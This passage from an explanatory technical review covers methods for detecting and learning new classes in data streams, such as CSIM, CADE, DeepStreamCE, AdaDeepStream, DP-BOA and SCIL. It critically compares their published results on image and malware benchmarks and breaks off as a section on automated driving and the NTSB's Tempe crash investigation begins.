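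Mustafa and colleagues also tried a simpler use of autoencoders. They trained one for each known class and declared an input new if all of them rebuilt it badly. This did poorly, even though they assumed the best error threshold was known. On Forest Cover, it missed 35% of new-class inputs and wrongly flagged 28% of known-class inputs.

OWADD, Komorniczak's paired-autoencoder method, uses the rebuilding error to detect new classes. One small autoencoder learns to rebuild the first batch of the stream, without labels. OWADD then estimates how common each size of error is in that batch, and flags a later input as new if its error has a low estimated density. It saves memory by storing single error values instead of whole inputs, but it evaluates each input alone and never checks whether the flagged inputs form a group.

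The test streams were artificial tables with 50 numbers per row and two known classes at the start. The results below are for streams with nine new classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates.

| Distance between classes | Method | Missed-new rate | False-new rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OWADD | 58.7% | 16.9% | 0.622 |
| Small | ECSMiner | 48.9% | 26.5% | 0.623 |
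| Large | OWADD | 5.4% | 14.8% | 0.899 |
| Large | ECSMiner | 0.4% | 34.3% | 0.826 |

Across the six stream types for which Komorniczak lists figures, each of the two methods had the higher balanced accuracy in three, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. MINAS beat both when the classes were far apart. ECSMiner ran without the labels it normally receives during the stream, so we can infer little from these results about how it would perform in an archive whose staff eventually label their pictures. Komorniczak leaves images to future work.

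### Pulling each class together

An autoencoder trained without labels isn't optimized to place two pictures of the same class close together. It may preserve a photograph's background, which helps it reconstruct the image, and lose a small object in the foreground. In *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics*, Gao, Wang and Chandra (2018) instead used the labels of the known classes to shape the feature space, in a method called CSIM.

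CSIM trains on triplets: an anchor picture, another picture of the same class, and a picture of a different class. Write d_same for the distance from the anchor to its classmate and d_other for the distance to the third picture. The loss is

triplet loss = max(0, log(d_same + 1) + 1 − log(d_other + 1))

Suppose a car lies 0.2 from another car and 1.5 from a cat. The loss is 0.18 + 1 − 0.92 = 0.26, so training moves the cars closer together and the cat farther away. When the distances reach 0.05 and 1.9, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. (All the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so no distance can exceed 2.)

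The same network has an independent yes/no output for each known class, and it learns both tasks at once. For each class, CSIM calculates a threshold from the outputs for stored pictures of that class. A new picture gets a known label if at least one output reaches its threshold. Otherwise it goes into a buffer.

When the buffer holds 1,000 pictures, CSIM groups them by their positions in feature space using DBSCAN, which joins points with enough close neighbours and so can find clusters of any shape. A person then labels one randomly chosen picture from each cluster, and CSIM gives that label to the whole cluster. If the label isn't on the list, the cluster is a new class.

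Unlike ECSMiner, CSIM doesn't require a cluster to be far from the known classes. Gao and colleagues explain that training gives the network no information about new classes, so a new class may form a dense cluster that is still fairly close to known ones. CSIM relies on a person's answer instead of a test for separation.

The tests of CSIM used four sets of small images, including Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing, and EMNIST, which shows handwritten letters and digits. Each stream began with about 30% of the classes known.

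| Images | ECSMiner, missed-new | CSIM, missed-new | CSIM, false-new | Labels CSIM requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.6% | 30.4% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 52.6% | 0.1% | 34% |
| EMNIST | 100% | 21.1% | 0.4% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 54.7% | 0.6% | 40% |

ECSMiner missed every new-class image on three of the four sets. This is much stronger evidence against using pixel distances than the SENCForest experiments. CSIM did far better but still gave a known label to more than half of the new-class images on CIFAR-10, the only set of ordinary photographs. CSIM's network was small, with one convolutional layer, and a larger network might well do better.

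The very low false-new rates are probably due partly to the people who supply the labels, since they can identify a cluster of known pictures before CSIM classifies it as new. CSIM needed labels for 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, people would have to label about 4,000 of every 10,000 uploads to the archive. CSIM uses one label per cluster, so the clusters must have contained fewer than three images on average, even if every image passed through the buffer.

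### New malware families

In computer security, someone usually creates a new class on purpose, whereas in a photo archive it appears by accident. Analysts sort malware into families of related programs, and attackers have an incentive to write a family that existing detectors don't recognise or to disguise an old one. *SEED* (2026) attributes drift in malware to new variants and to attackers who obfuscate the code of existing programs.

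Security researchers tend to call all of this concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a more useful division into semantic and covariate shift. A semantic shift, which is the same as concept evolution, occurs when previously unseen malware families appear. A covariate shift occurs when known families evolve or when attackers pack them, which means wrapping the program so that its contents look different.

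CADE is aimed mainly at unseen families. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, train a separate autoencoder to watch the stream while the original classifier goes on assigning labels. Its loss has two parts:

loss = (rebuilding error) + λ × (contrastive loss)

The contrastive loss applies to pairs of training samples. If two samples belong to the same family, the loss is d², where d is their distance in the compressed space. If they belong to different families, the loss is (m − d)² when d is below a margin m, and zero otherwise. With a margin of 10, two samples from the same family at a distance of 2 have a loss of 4, and two from different families at a distance of 4 have a loss of 36. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts.

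After training, CADE calculates the centre of each family and the median distance of its members from that centre. It also calculates the family's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much those distances typically vary. A new sample at distance d from the centre gets the score

score = |d − median distance| / MAD

CADE flags a sample if its lowest score across all families exceeds 3.5. Suppose one family has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5. A sample at distance 5 scores |5 − 2| / 0.5 = 6 and doesn't fit. In a looser family with a median of 4 and a MAD of 2, a sample at the same distance scores 0.5 and fits easily. Each family therefore gets its own distance limit without anyone setting it by hand. Because the score uses an absolute value, even a sample at the exact centre of the tight family scores 4, so CADE would flag it unless it fitted another family.

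Unlike the archive, CADE also lists, for each flagged sample, a small set of features that account for most of its distance from the nearest family. These features give an analyst a starting point for deciding whether the sample belongs to a new family or a modified old one.

Yang and colleagues report an average F1 of at least 0.96 on Android malware and on records of network attacks. They also worked with a security company that supplied 20,613 Windows programs from 395 families. After training on 10 families, CADE reached an F1 of 0.95 on a test with 160 unseen ones. These new classes are far more varied than those in most image studies. However, F1 rises with the share of new samples, and a test with 160 new families and 10 known ones may well consist mostly of new samples.

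Later results are much less favourable. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) compares CADE with a triplet-trained autoencoder that flags samples using either the MAD rule or DBSCAN. Each row of the table shows results with a different Android family left out. The third column, calculated from the published sample counts, gives the F1 of a detector that labels every sample as new.

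| Family left out | Share of test samples | Everything declared new | CADE | Triplets with MAD | Triplets with DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | 66% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DroidKungFu | 56% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Plankton | 54% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GinMaster | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BaseBridge | 36% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Iconosys | 19% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
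| Kmin | 19% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| FakeDoc | 17% | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

CADE's F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.38, but most of that decline follows the falling share of new samples. In every row, CADE's F1 is only 0.06 to 0.15 higher than the F1 from labelling every sample new. These scores are hard to reconcile with the original average of 0.96. Researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune an old one carefully, and the data may have been prepared differently.

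Scores vary with the unseen family, even when it makes up the same share of the test. GinMaster and BaseBridge each make up 36% of their tests, yet triplets with DBSCAN score 0.85 on one and 0.98 on the other. On a second collection of malware, the 2025 paper reports an F1 of 0.99 when the unseen family is berbew and 0.51 when it is sfone. Sfone made up 59% of its test, so labeling every sample as new would have scored 0.74. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) also cautions that separation varies across families.

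One possible cause is the choice of input features. The supplement to *CADE* explains that, to keep the Android test realistic, Yang and colleagues used only features that appeared in the training data, such as permissions and text strings. If a new family requests a permission that no training sample requests, the input omits it, and the autoencoder receives only the features that the new family shares with the old ones.

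Later security researchers have mostly tried to improve CADE's feature space. According to *FARM* (2026), one successor adds a loss that pushes stable and drifting samples apart. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) trains the autoencoder to recognise explicit behaviours as well as families, because different families often share behaviours. These changes may help when a new family resembles a known one by chance, but an attacker who knows how the detector works could still design a family to resemble a known one. The families in these data sets came from ordinary attacks, so the results don't show how often that would succeed.

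### DeepStreamCE

DeepStreamCE leaves the classifier unchanged and reads its activations. Chambers and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes at a time. DeepStreamCE reads eight layers, on the view that several layers together describe a picture better than one, whereas most detectors that work on a trained network use only its last one or two.

For one small picture, the eight layers produce 47,104 activations, more than a third of which come from the earliest of the eight, judging by VGG16's layout. Clustering works badly with so many dimensions, so an autoencoder trained on the activations of the training pictures reduces them to 100. Chambers and colleagues describe this autoencoder as equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A new class may differ from the known ones in other directions.

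DeepStreamCE then builds a separate clusterer for each known class and fills it with the compressed activations of that class's training pictures, leaving out any that the network mislabels. The clusterer is MCOD, an algorithm designed to find outliers in streams. It forms a small cluster wherever enough points lie close together, based on a distance, R, and the number of neighbours a cluster needs, k. Chambers and colleagues set R to 0.04 and k to 80.

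When a picture arrives, VGG16 labels it as usual. If the label is "ship", DeepStreamCE compresses the picture's activations and compares them only with the ship clusterer. The picture counts as a ship if it is within R/2 (0.02 here) of a cluster's centre, and as new if it is farther than 3R/2 (0.06) from every centre. The published formula doesn't cover pictures between these two limits, but the accompanying text suggests that they also count as new.

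DeepStreamCE uses a streaming algorithm but judges each picture alone. The clusterer has room for the training pictures and one more, so an earlier bus can't affect the decision about a later one, and the method doesn't recognise a run of fifty buses as a group. The archive could add that step by running ECSMiner's cohesion test on the 100 numbers for each flagged picture, but Chambers and colleagues didn't try this.

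The table compares DeepStreamCE with OpenMax, a modified output layer, on all eight combinations of classes. The false-new rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Trained on | New class | DeepStreamCE recall | DeepStreamCE false-new | DeepStreamCE F | OpenMax recall | OpenMax F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile | frog | 57% | 15% | 0.638 | 18% | 0.284 |
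| ship, truck | cat | 41% | 26% | 0.436 | 10% | 0.170 |
| airplane, truck | deer | 51% | 26% | 0.518 | 8% | 0.081 |
| ship, truck | bird | 50% | 25% | 0.531 | 9% | 0.158 |
| airplane, ship | bird | 19% | 17% | 0.281 | 23% | 0.206 |
| ship, truck | automobile | 5% | 9% | 0.088 | 6% | 0.104 |
| cat, frog | deer | 85% | 58% | 0.698 | 0% | 0.000 |
| cat, deer | horse | 27% | 24% | 0.357 | 13% | 0.182 |

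DeepStreamCE had a higher F-measure than OpenMax in seven of the eight cases. In a statistical test, the probability of a difference this consistent arising by chance was 1.6%. DeepStreamCE was slower, taking 324 milliseconds per image compared with 257 for OpenMax on a machine with four graphics processors.

In three of the tests, the known classes were ship and truck, and DeepStreamCE's recall was 50% for birds, 41% for cats and 5% for automobiles. Recall also depended on the known classes. For birds, it dropped from 50% to 19% when airplanes replaced trucks, probably because birds and airplanes often appear against the sky. Readers would have judged the method very differently if Chambers and colleagues had published only the frog result than if they had published only the automobile result.

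### How strong the DeepStreamCE evidence is

DeepStreamCE beat OpenMax, but OpenMax is a weak baseline here because it relies on unusual patterns across the logits, and a network with two classes has only two logits. A better baseline is again a detector that labels every picture as new. Half the pictures in DeepStreamCE's tests were new, so that detector would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.667. Only one of DeepStreamCE's eight results, the 0.698 for deer, is higher.

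Even that result is weaker than it looks, because DeepStreamCE found 85% of the deer but also flagged about 58% of the cats and frogs. One likely reason is that it uses the same radius, R, for every class. If pictures of cats and frogs vary more than pictures of vehicles, a radius that suits vehicles will leave many of them outside every cluster. CADE's MAD rule is designed to handle this. The frog test is more convincing, despite its lower F-measure, because DeepStreamCE flagged 57% of the new pictures and only about 15% of the known ones. For automobiles, it flagged known pictures more often than new ones.

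The tests also differed between the two methods. DeepStreamCE's figures are averages over four runs, each with 250 known and 250 new pictures, while OpenMax's come from a single run with 2,000 known and 1,000 new ones. The smaller share of new pictures lowers OpenMax's precision. But adjusting its results to an even mix raises its F-measure by at most 0.06, and DeepStreamCE still scores higher in the same seven cases.

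The even mix is a bigger problem for predicting how DeepStreamCE would perform in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads show buses and DeepStreamCE does as well on them as it did on frogs. It would flag 57 buses and about 1,500 other pictures, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be right.

Two further choices probably made the test easier. First, Chambers and colleagues removed known pictures that VGG16 labelled wrongly, which an archive can't do without knowing the true labels. Such pictures tend to be unusual, so many would have added to the false alarms. Second, they chose R and k based on precision and recall in tests that included new classes, but a real archive has no pictures of its future classes to tune with. This tuning isn't unfair to OpenMax, because they tuned its settings by experiment too.

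A network with only two classes may produce activations that are unusually bad for detecting new classes. VGG16 needs only a few features to separate ships from trucks, and Dietterich and Guyer found that networks trained on more classes were better at detecting new ones. DeepStreamCE might therefore do better on a classifier with a hundred classes, although it would need a hundred clusterers.

The doctoral thesis *A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks* (Chambers, 2024) presents a later outlier detector that follows how activations change through the network. The detector had an F1 2% to 30% higher than that of leading open-set methods and was 5 to 100 times faster. Chambers also criticises detectors that have to wait for a cluster to form, because they react slowly. The criticism is fair, but these detectors need the wait to distinguish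 a new class, such as buses, from a set of bad photographs.

### New species or changed conditions

Unusual activations don't show whether a picture contains a new class, such as buses, or a known class in new conditions, such as cars in fog. Only the buses need a new folder in the archive. Tematelewo (2024) built a test for this problem in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, using photographs taken by automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. A network was trained on daytime pictures of ten kinds of animal, including elephants and zebras. In separate trials, it was then shown new species such as cheetahs and baboons, new activities such as eating, and new conditions such as night, snow and fog.

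Tematelewo's system uses different parts of the network to detect different kinds of change. Low logits suggest an unfamiliar animal. To detect changed conditions, the system takes the activations of an early layer, which respond to simple image properties, reduces them to 64 numbers and estimates how common such values are in the training data. A small classifier combines these signals and predicts the kind of change in each picture. Unlike the archive, it has some examples of unfamiliar pictures to learn from, though none of the new species in the trials.

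The system separated pictures of new species from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83. For changes in conditions, the AUROC was 1.00 at night, 0.84 at dawn and dusk, 0.74 in snow and 0.56 in fog. Fog was barely detectable, even though the developers had examples of three of these four conditions when they set up the system.

The system detects change by comparing the scores of the latest 40 pictures with those of the first 300. Once it raises an alarm, it can request human labels for up to half of the pictures that follow. In the trial without any change, it raised a false alarm and requested 570 unnecessary labels. Tematelewo had set the false alarm rate at 10% of such trials, so a single failure may have been chance.

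Detecting the new species was easier than learning to recognise them. In that trial, people labelled 720 pictures and the system retrained its network on them. Its average F1 on the new species rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, because it completely failed to learn the rare ones.

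## Teaching a deployed network the new class

Even after the archive's staff know that buses have arrived, the network has no output for them. The staff have to label some of the pictures, add a fifth output and train it on a few examples, while making sure the network can still recognize cars, dogs, cats and airplanes.

Adding an output for the new class is easy. In VGG16, each class has 4,096 weights and one constant in the last layer, so a fifth class adds 4,097 numbers. Training these numbers is harder because the archive may have thousands of labelled cars but only fifty buses.

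### Why training on buses alone erases cars

The simplest plan is to continue training on the fifty buses. This causes forgetting, a loss of accuracy on the old classes, and a network with two features is enough to show how. Suppose a picture of a car has an activation of 3 for wheels and 0 for a row of windows, while a bus has 3 and 2. At first, the car logit equals the wheel activation, and all the bus weights are zero. Each training step on a bus picture changes the weights as follows:

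change in bus weights = step size × (1 − bus's share) × activations

change in car weights = −step size × car's share × activations

The table shows what happens when the network trains repeatedly on one bus picture with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Wheel weight for car | Wheel weight for bus | Bus's share on the bus picture | Car's share on a car picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5% | 95% |
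| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 37% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 75% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 85% | 43% |

After three training steps, the network labels the car as a bus. Both vehicles have wheels, so each step moves some of the wheel weight from car to bus, and training includes no pictures of cars that would move it back. In a full network, training also changes the inner layers, which can damage the features for cats even though cats look nothing like buses.

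Now suppose that every step also includes a stored picture of a car. After three steps, the network gives "car" a 65% share on the car picture and "bus" a 71% share on the bus picture. Further steps raise both shares, because the network learns to rely on the row of windows, which only the bus has.

### Replay, distillation and frozen layers

Experience replay (ER) is the simplest form of this remedy. The system keeps a small memory of earlier pictures and mixes some of them into each round of training. It often chooses which pictures to keep by reservoir sampling. Once a 5,000-picture memory is full, the system stores the n-th picture with probability 5,000/n, replacing a random stored one, so every picture seen so far is equally likely to be in the memory. If 1% of uploads show buses, the memory holds about 50 of them.

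Maximally Interfered Retrieval (MIR) estimates how the new pictures would change the weights, then replays the stored pictures whose loss would rise most. In the archive, it would probably replay pictures of cars before pictures of cats.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old pictures and uses distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. While the new network learns the bus label, LwF penalises it if its four old outputs for a bus picture differ from the shares the old network gave, such as 67% for car. This preserves how the old outputs respond to buses, but protects their response to cats only indirectly.

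iCaRL combines replay with distillation. In its original form, it also ignores the last layer when it labels a picture and picks the class whose stored examples have the nearest average in feature space. A last layer that has seen too many recent buses therefore can't bias the answer.

A system can also freeze the inner layers and train only the last ones. This is fast and protects the learned features, but the network can still forget old classes. In the example, changes to the last layer alone made it mislabel the car, so freezing works best with replay. Freezing also can't help if the frozen layers never learned a feature that distinguishes buses.

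Concept drift is a problem for replay because stored pictures may have outdated labels. If the staff decide that a dog in a car now belongs under "dog", replay keeps training the network on the old rule. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) proposes the reactive subspace buffer (RSB), which sorts stored examples into clusters and tracks the most recent inputs near each one. An input close to a cluster of another class is a possible sign of drift. RSB can then relabel the cluster or split it, as Chambers explains.

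### AdaDeepStream as a complete loop

AdaDeepStream connects detection to training. It wraps around a trained image network (VGG16 in the tests) and processes the stream in windows of 100 images.

It first reduces each picture's activations to a short list. In the version that worked more consistently, it takes the strongest activation of each channel in a block of layers, adds matching values from the block's first layer, and averages these in 16 sections. It also averages the last hidden layer in 32 sections. DeepStreamCE used an autoencoder for this step, but Chambers found that it needed too much memory and computing power.

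The short list goes to a Hoeffding adaptive tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive and can replace branches that have become inaccurate. The tree has learned the same classes as the network, so each picture gets one label from each. AdaDeepStream records 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ, and passes the record to a drift detector called DDM. AdaDeepStream needs no true labels up to this point.

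DDM tracks the share p of disagreements and its standard deviation s, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) after n pictures. It stores both values from the point where p + s was lowest, gives a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations, and signals a change at three. If the labels differed on 50 of the first 1,000 pictures, p is 0.05, s is 0.0069, and the limit for a change is 0.0707. If the labels differ on 40% of later pictures, p + s passes the limit after about 40 of them.

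Neither the tree nor the network has a label for buses, so the method works only if they make different mistakes. If both label every bus as a car, the record is all zeros and DDM never detects a change. Chambers found that detection worked better when two new classes came from different categories, such as an animal and a vehicle.

After a warning or a change, people label the 100 pictures in that window. The two windows before it may also contain new pictures, so AdaDeepStream labels those with a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the human labels. It keeps the windows from the last five alarms and adds up to 100 stored examples of each class found in them. It then trains a copy of the network on this mixture for three epochs (passes through the data), updating only the classification layers. The copy replaces the deployed network, and the tree also learns the new class so that buses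 stop causing alarms. Training continues in the background, using the nearest-neighbour classifier's labels instead of human ones.

AdaDeepStream replays only classes that appeared around recent alarms, so the archive's network could stop recognizing airplanes if members stopped uploading them. Chambers and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a real system doesn't need to recall every class forever.

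### What the AdaDeepStream tests measured

The main tests began with eight known classes, or ten for CIFAR-100, and introduced two new ones in seven patterns, including abrupt, gradual and recurring arrival. For CIFAR-100, the classes were broad groups such as "flowers" and "insects". The table gives accuracy after adaptation, averaged over the seven patterns using figures from Chambers's thesis. The first five rows use AdaDeepStream's detector and differ only in how they retrain the network. CPE, which learns a feature space with compact classes, and RSB are complete systems.

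| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDeepStream | 72.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| ER | 52.4% | 28.6% | 55.1% |
| iCaRL | 23.0% | 28.3% | 36.5% |
| LwF | 20.9% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| MIR | 16.7% | 14.1% | 19.1% |
| RSB | 40.5% | 13.1% | 69.5% |
| CPE | 45.5% | 12.4% | 89.0% |

Chambers and colleagues report average gains of 27% over ER, the next best way of retraining, and 24% over CPE, the next best complete system. The thesis figures show that these are percentage points. But CPE was clearly better on Fashion-MNIST, where the classes form more compact and distinct groups.

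The baselines make the gains hard to interpret. With 12 classes, guessing gives about 8% accuracy, so MIR, RSB and CPE did little better than guessing on CIFAR-100, where they scored 12% to 14%. ER, iCaRL, LwF and MIR used settings from a survey and trained only on windows that people had labelled, whereas AdaDeepStream also trained on windows it had labelled itself. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a network learned the new classes, because it includes pictures from known classes.

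AdaDeepStream took 7.69 seconds to adapt, compared with 420 seconds for CPE. RSB took 2 seconds, but it adapts after every window, and Chambers saw little effect from any single round. None of these figures include the time people spend supplying the labels.

AdaDeepStream's accuracy also varied more than that of other methods, with separate results ranging from 43% to 96%. The thesis gives a standard deviation of 0.684, which can't be right because the limit for accuracies between 0 and 1 is about 0.5. Chambers plausibly suggests that the results vary because the detector relies on the network's own predictions, so one poor round of training makes the next detection less reliable.

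### Had the network already seen the "new" classes?

VGG16 started these tests with weights trained on ImageNet, so it had already learned from labelled pictures of every CIFAR-10 class that the tests held back as new. The held-back pairs were dog and truck, airplane and automobile, and cat and horse. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, trailer trucks, airliners, sports cars, several kinds of cat, and the sorrel, a reddish-brown horse.

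These classes were still new to the network because it had no output for them when the stream began. But it probably had features for fur, hooves and wings, and training only the classification layers can succeed when such features exist. The tests therefore measure how quickly a network can learn to label a class it already represents well. A network that labels a photo archive may often have the features it needs, but one that meets a disease unlike anything in its original training may not, and three epochs of training on the last layers might then achieve little.

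ER, iCaRL, LwF and MIR started from the same weights, so this advantage doesn't explain why AdaDeepStream outperformed them. Repeating the tests with a network that had never seen any of the held-back classes would show how much of AdaDeepStream's accuracy depends on ImageNet.

### Discovering classes without labels

Category discovery aims to find new classes without needing people to label the alarm window. *PACO* (2026) describes how the field has widened its task. In novel category discovery, the system has labelled pictures of known classes and a pool of unlabelled pictures from new ones. In generalised category discovery, the unlabelled pool can contain both known and new classes. The archive could collect a month of uploads and sort them into the four known classes and however many new groups it finds.

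A typical method first trains a feature space in which two altered copies of the same picture lie close together, as do labelled pictures of the same class. It then runs k-means on the whole pool, keeping each labelled picture in its class's cluster. Since k-means needs the number of clusters, it is common to try several numbers and keep the one that best reproduces the known labels. With three clusters, cats and dogs might merge, and with twelve, cars might split. But four clusters could reproduce the known labels perfectly while grouping every bus with the cars, so this test can miss a new class that lies next to a known one.

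On-the-fly category discovery does not use the pool. *Learning through Creation* (2026) defines it as training a system only on labelled known classes, then having it handle unlabelled inputs one by one. SMILE, the method that introduced the task, turns each picture into a short binary code and compares codes. With 16-digit codes, small differences between two buses can give them different codes and so different classes. In *TALON*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this "category explosion".

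Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, replace the codes with a comparison of probabilities. For each picture, their method computes

score for class k = (number of pictures in k) × (density of k at this point)

score for a new class = α × (density expected of an unseen class)

and takes the highest. The density measures how typical the picture's activations would be of the class, allowing for the class's own shape and spread. For an unseen class, the method uses a broad density estimated from the known classes. Densities in a space of 768 dimensions can differ by enormous factors, so a very small α of 10⁻⁹ still leaves room for new classes. Suppose "car" has 1,000 pictures and a density of 10⁻²⁰ at some bus, while the density for an unseen class is 10⁻⁶. The scores are 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵, so the bus starts a new class. When another bus joins, the method updates the class's centre and shape. Without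 such updates, accuracy on new bird species in the CUB dataset fell from 51.6% to 27.0%.

The table gives accuracy on known classes, then on new ones. PHE is a later method that uses several codes per class.

| Images | SMILE | PHE | DP-BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs by breed (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 42.1% / 40.7% | 53.8% / 45.4% | 63.6% / 56.6% |
| Birds by species (CUB) | 50.9% / 22.9% | 55.8% / 27.0% | 57.2% / 51.6% |
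| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% / 31.7% | 72.1% / 27.9% | 75.0% / 32.0% |
| Cars by model (Stanford Cars) | 46.6% / 16.2% | 61.9% / 16.8% | 58.8% / 19.7% |
| ImageNet100 | 74.2% / 13.4% | 80.2% / 10.9% | 75.8% / 12.7% |

These figures come from matching each true class with at most one group after the stream ends. If a system splits 100 buses into groups of 60 and 40, it gets at most 60 right. The groups have no names, so someone still has to look at them before the archive can label a folder.

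DP-BOA is far better than the older methods on birds but hardly better on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet100. Its network started with features learned from ImageNet without labels, yet it correctly grouped only 13% of the pictures from ImageNet100's new classes. Training a network early on with unlabeled pictures of a class evidently doesn't guarantee that it will group them together later. Sync, which also uses a vision-language model and a few human labels, reached 22.8% on the same new classes.

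DP-BOA estimates the number of classes much better than it assigns pictures to them. It estimated 177 classes of car when there were 196, while SMILE estimated 896 and PHE 709. But its accuracy on the new car models was 19.7%, so most of their pictures were in the wrong groups, which no one could tell from the count alone.

These methods usually freeze the network after its first training. Wu and colleagues argue that this wastes information in the stream, so their method, TALON, also updates the network. It stores an average direction in feature space for each class and starts a new class when a picture isn't similar enough to any of these averages. At intervals, it moves each average towards the pictures assigned to it, and moves it further if the class has many confident matches. It also trains the network to make more confident predictions and to keep features near their class averages.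 Wu and colleagues report substantial gains on new classes, but training for confidence also strengthens wrong assignments.

### Learning from drifting, unlabelled and unbalanced streams

New classes are usually rare at first, and the known classes may be drifting when a new one arrives. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) presents SCIL, a method for streams with both problems and no labels after the initial training. An autoencoder compresses each input, and a small network classifies the compressed version. SCIL treats the input as new if the autoencoder rebuilds it with a larger error than any stored member of the predicted class.

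SCIL keeps 1,000 recent inputs from the most common class and 30 from each of the others, along with a separate queue for inputs that seem to belong to a new class. When that queue reaches 30, SCIL treats its contents as a class and trains a new model on all the queues, adding interpolated examples of the small classes. For instance, if two buses have wheel activations of 2 and 4, it might add an artificial bus with an activation of 3. It also retrains every 2,000 inputs to follow drift, using its own earlier predictions as labels.

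The tests used the geometric mean of the recalls for all classes, which falls sharply if recall is low for even one class. Recalls of 95% on four classes and 50% on buses give 0.84, and zero recall on buses gives zero. The table compares SCIL with a frozen version of itself and with the best of eight other methods.

| Data | Frozen model | Best other method | SCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, from 2 classes to 10 | 0.209 | 0.954 | 0.920 |
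| Forest cover | 0.658 | 0.736 | 0.914 |
| Space Shuttle records | 0.466 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| KDD Cup 99 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Water contamination | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

SCIL had the highest score on six of the nine data sets. On the last two in the table, learning the new classes barely improved on a frozen model. The method that beat SCIL on MNIST made many more mistakes on common digits, and its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with SCIL's 97%. These are strong results, but much of the drift was artificial, such as multiplying every value by 0.9, and the only images tested were handwritten digits.

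SCIL's weak point is the queue for new inputs, because inputs from known classes also end up there when the autoencoder reconstructs them badly. On MNIST, stray zeros entered the queue for the digit 2, and interpolation spread the new class around the zeros. Li and colleagues added a correction step that estimates the centre of each queue and discards the members farthest from it. This improved the results, especially for new classes that resembled known ones.

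The correction works only if the queue consists mainly of the new class. If buses are rare, false alarms can fill most of the queue, as they can with SENCForest's buffer. The queue's centre then lies among the false alarms, and the correction may discard the buses.

### When a mistake becomes a class

An ordinary false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but if the system updates itself, a false alarm can permanently change how it labels later inputs. Suppose the archive's detector collects 30 overexposed photographs and the network learns them as a fifth class. The network then assigns later overexposed cars and dogs to that class. If it also trains on its own predictions, these pictures become further examples of the false class. Gu and colleagues raise this problem for on-the-fly discovery, where a single picture can start a class and early false classes spread errors to later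 decisions.

An attacker could exploit the same process. Thirty similar, unusual uploads could be enough to fill SCIL's queue, and one could start a class in DP-BOA or TALON. An attacker could also gradually alter a known class, such as cars, by uploading pictures just similar enough to be classified as cars. If each update moves the class average 5% of the way towards these pictures, 20 updates move it about 64% of the way. The published tests of AdaDeepStream, DP-BOA and SCIL held back ordinary classes and included no inputs designed to mislead the system, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how well these systems would handle an attack.

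Human review interrupts this process but takes much longer than the computation. At five seconds per picture, labelling one AdaDeepStream window takes over eight minutes, while training takes less than eight seconds. With 100,000 uploads a day and an alarm after every 5,000, staff would label 2,000 pictures a day, which would take nearly three hours. The detector still saves most of the labelling time, since labelling every upload would take about 139 hours.

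The staff could save more work by checking only a few pictures from each proposed class, but they might miss that a group is mixed. If 30% of the group doesn't belong, checking one random picture will expose the problem 30% of the time, and checking five will expose it 83% of the time. For medical scans, a specialist must do each check, and regulators' rules on software updates may add steps.

Checking the labels doesn't show how training affected accuracy on the old classes. AdaDeepStream's published algorithm replaces the deployed network as soon as the copy has finished training, without testing the copy. The archive could test the copy on pictures held back from training and keep the old network in case accuracy falls. With 100 held-back cars and an accuracy of 90%, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, so this test would detect a large drop but could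 miss slow forgetting over many updates.

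## Unseen objects on the road

The photo archive can hold back a doubtful picture until someone has time to look at it. A car going 45 mph covers 20 metres a second, so it has a few seconds at most to decide what to do about an object ahead. It can't wait for fifty similar objects, as ECSMiner would, because it may meet a strange object only once.

Labels also have more influence in a car than in the archive, where they determine which folder a picture goes into. In a driving system, a label can determine where the software predicts an object will be two seconds from now.

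### From detection to braking

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, and published a detailed account of how this works. The crash involved a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system.

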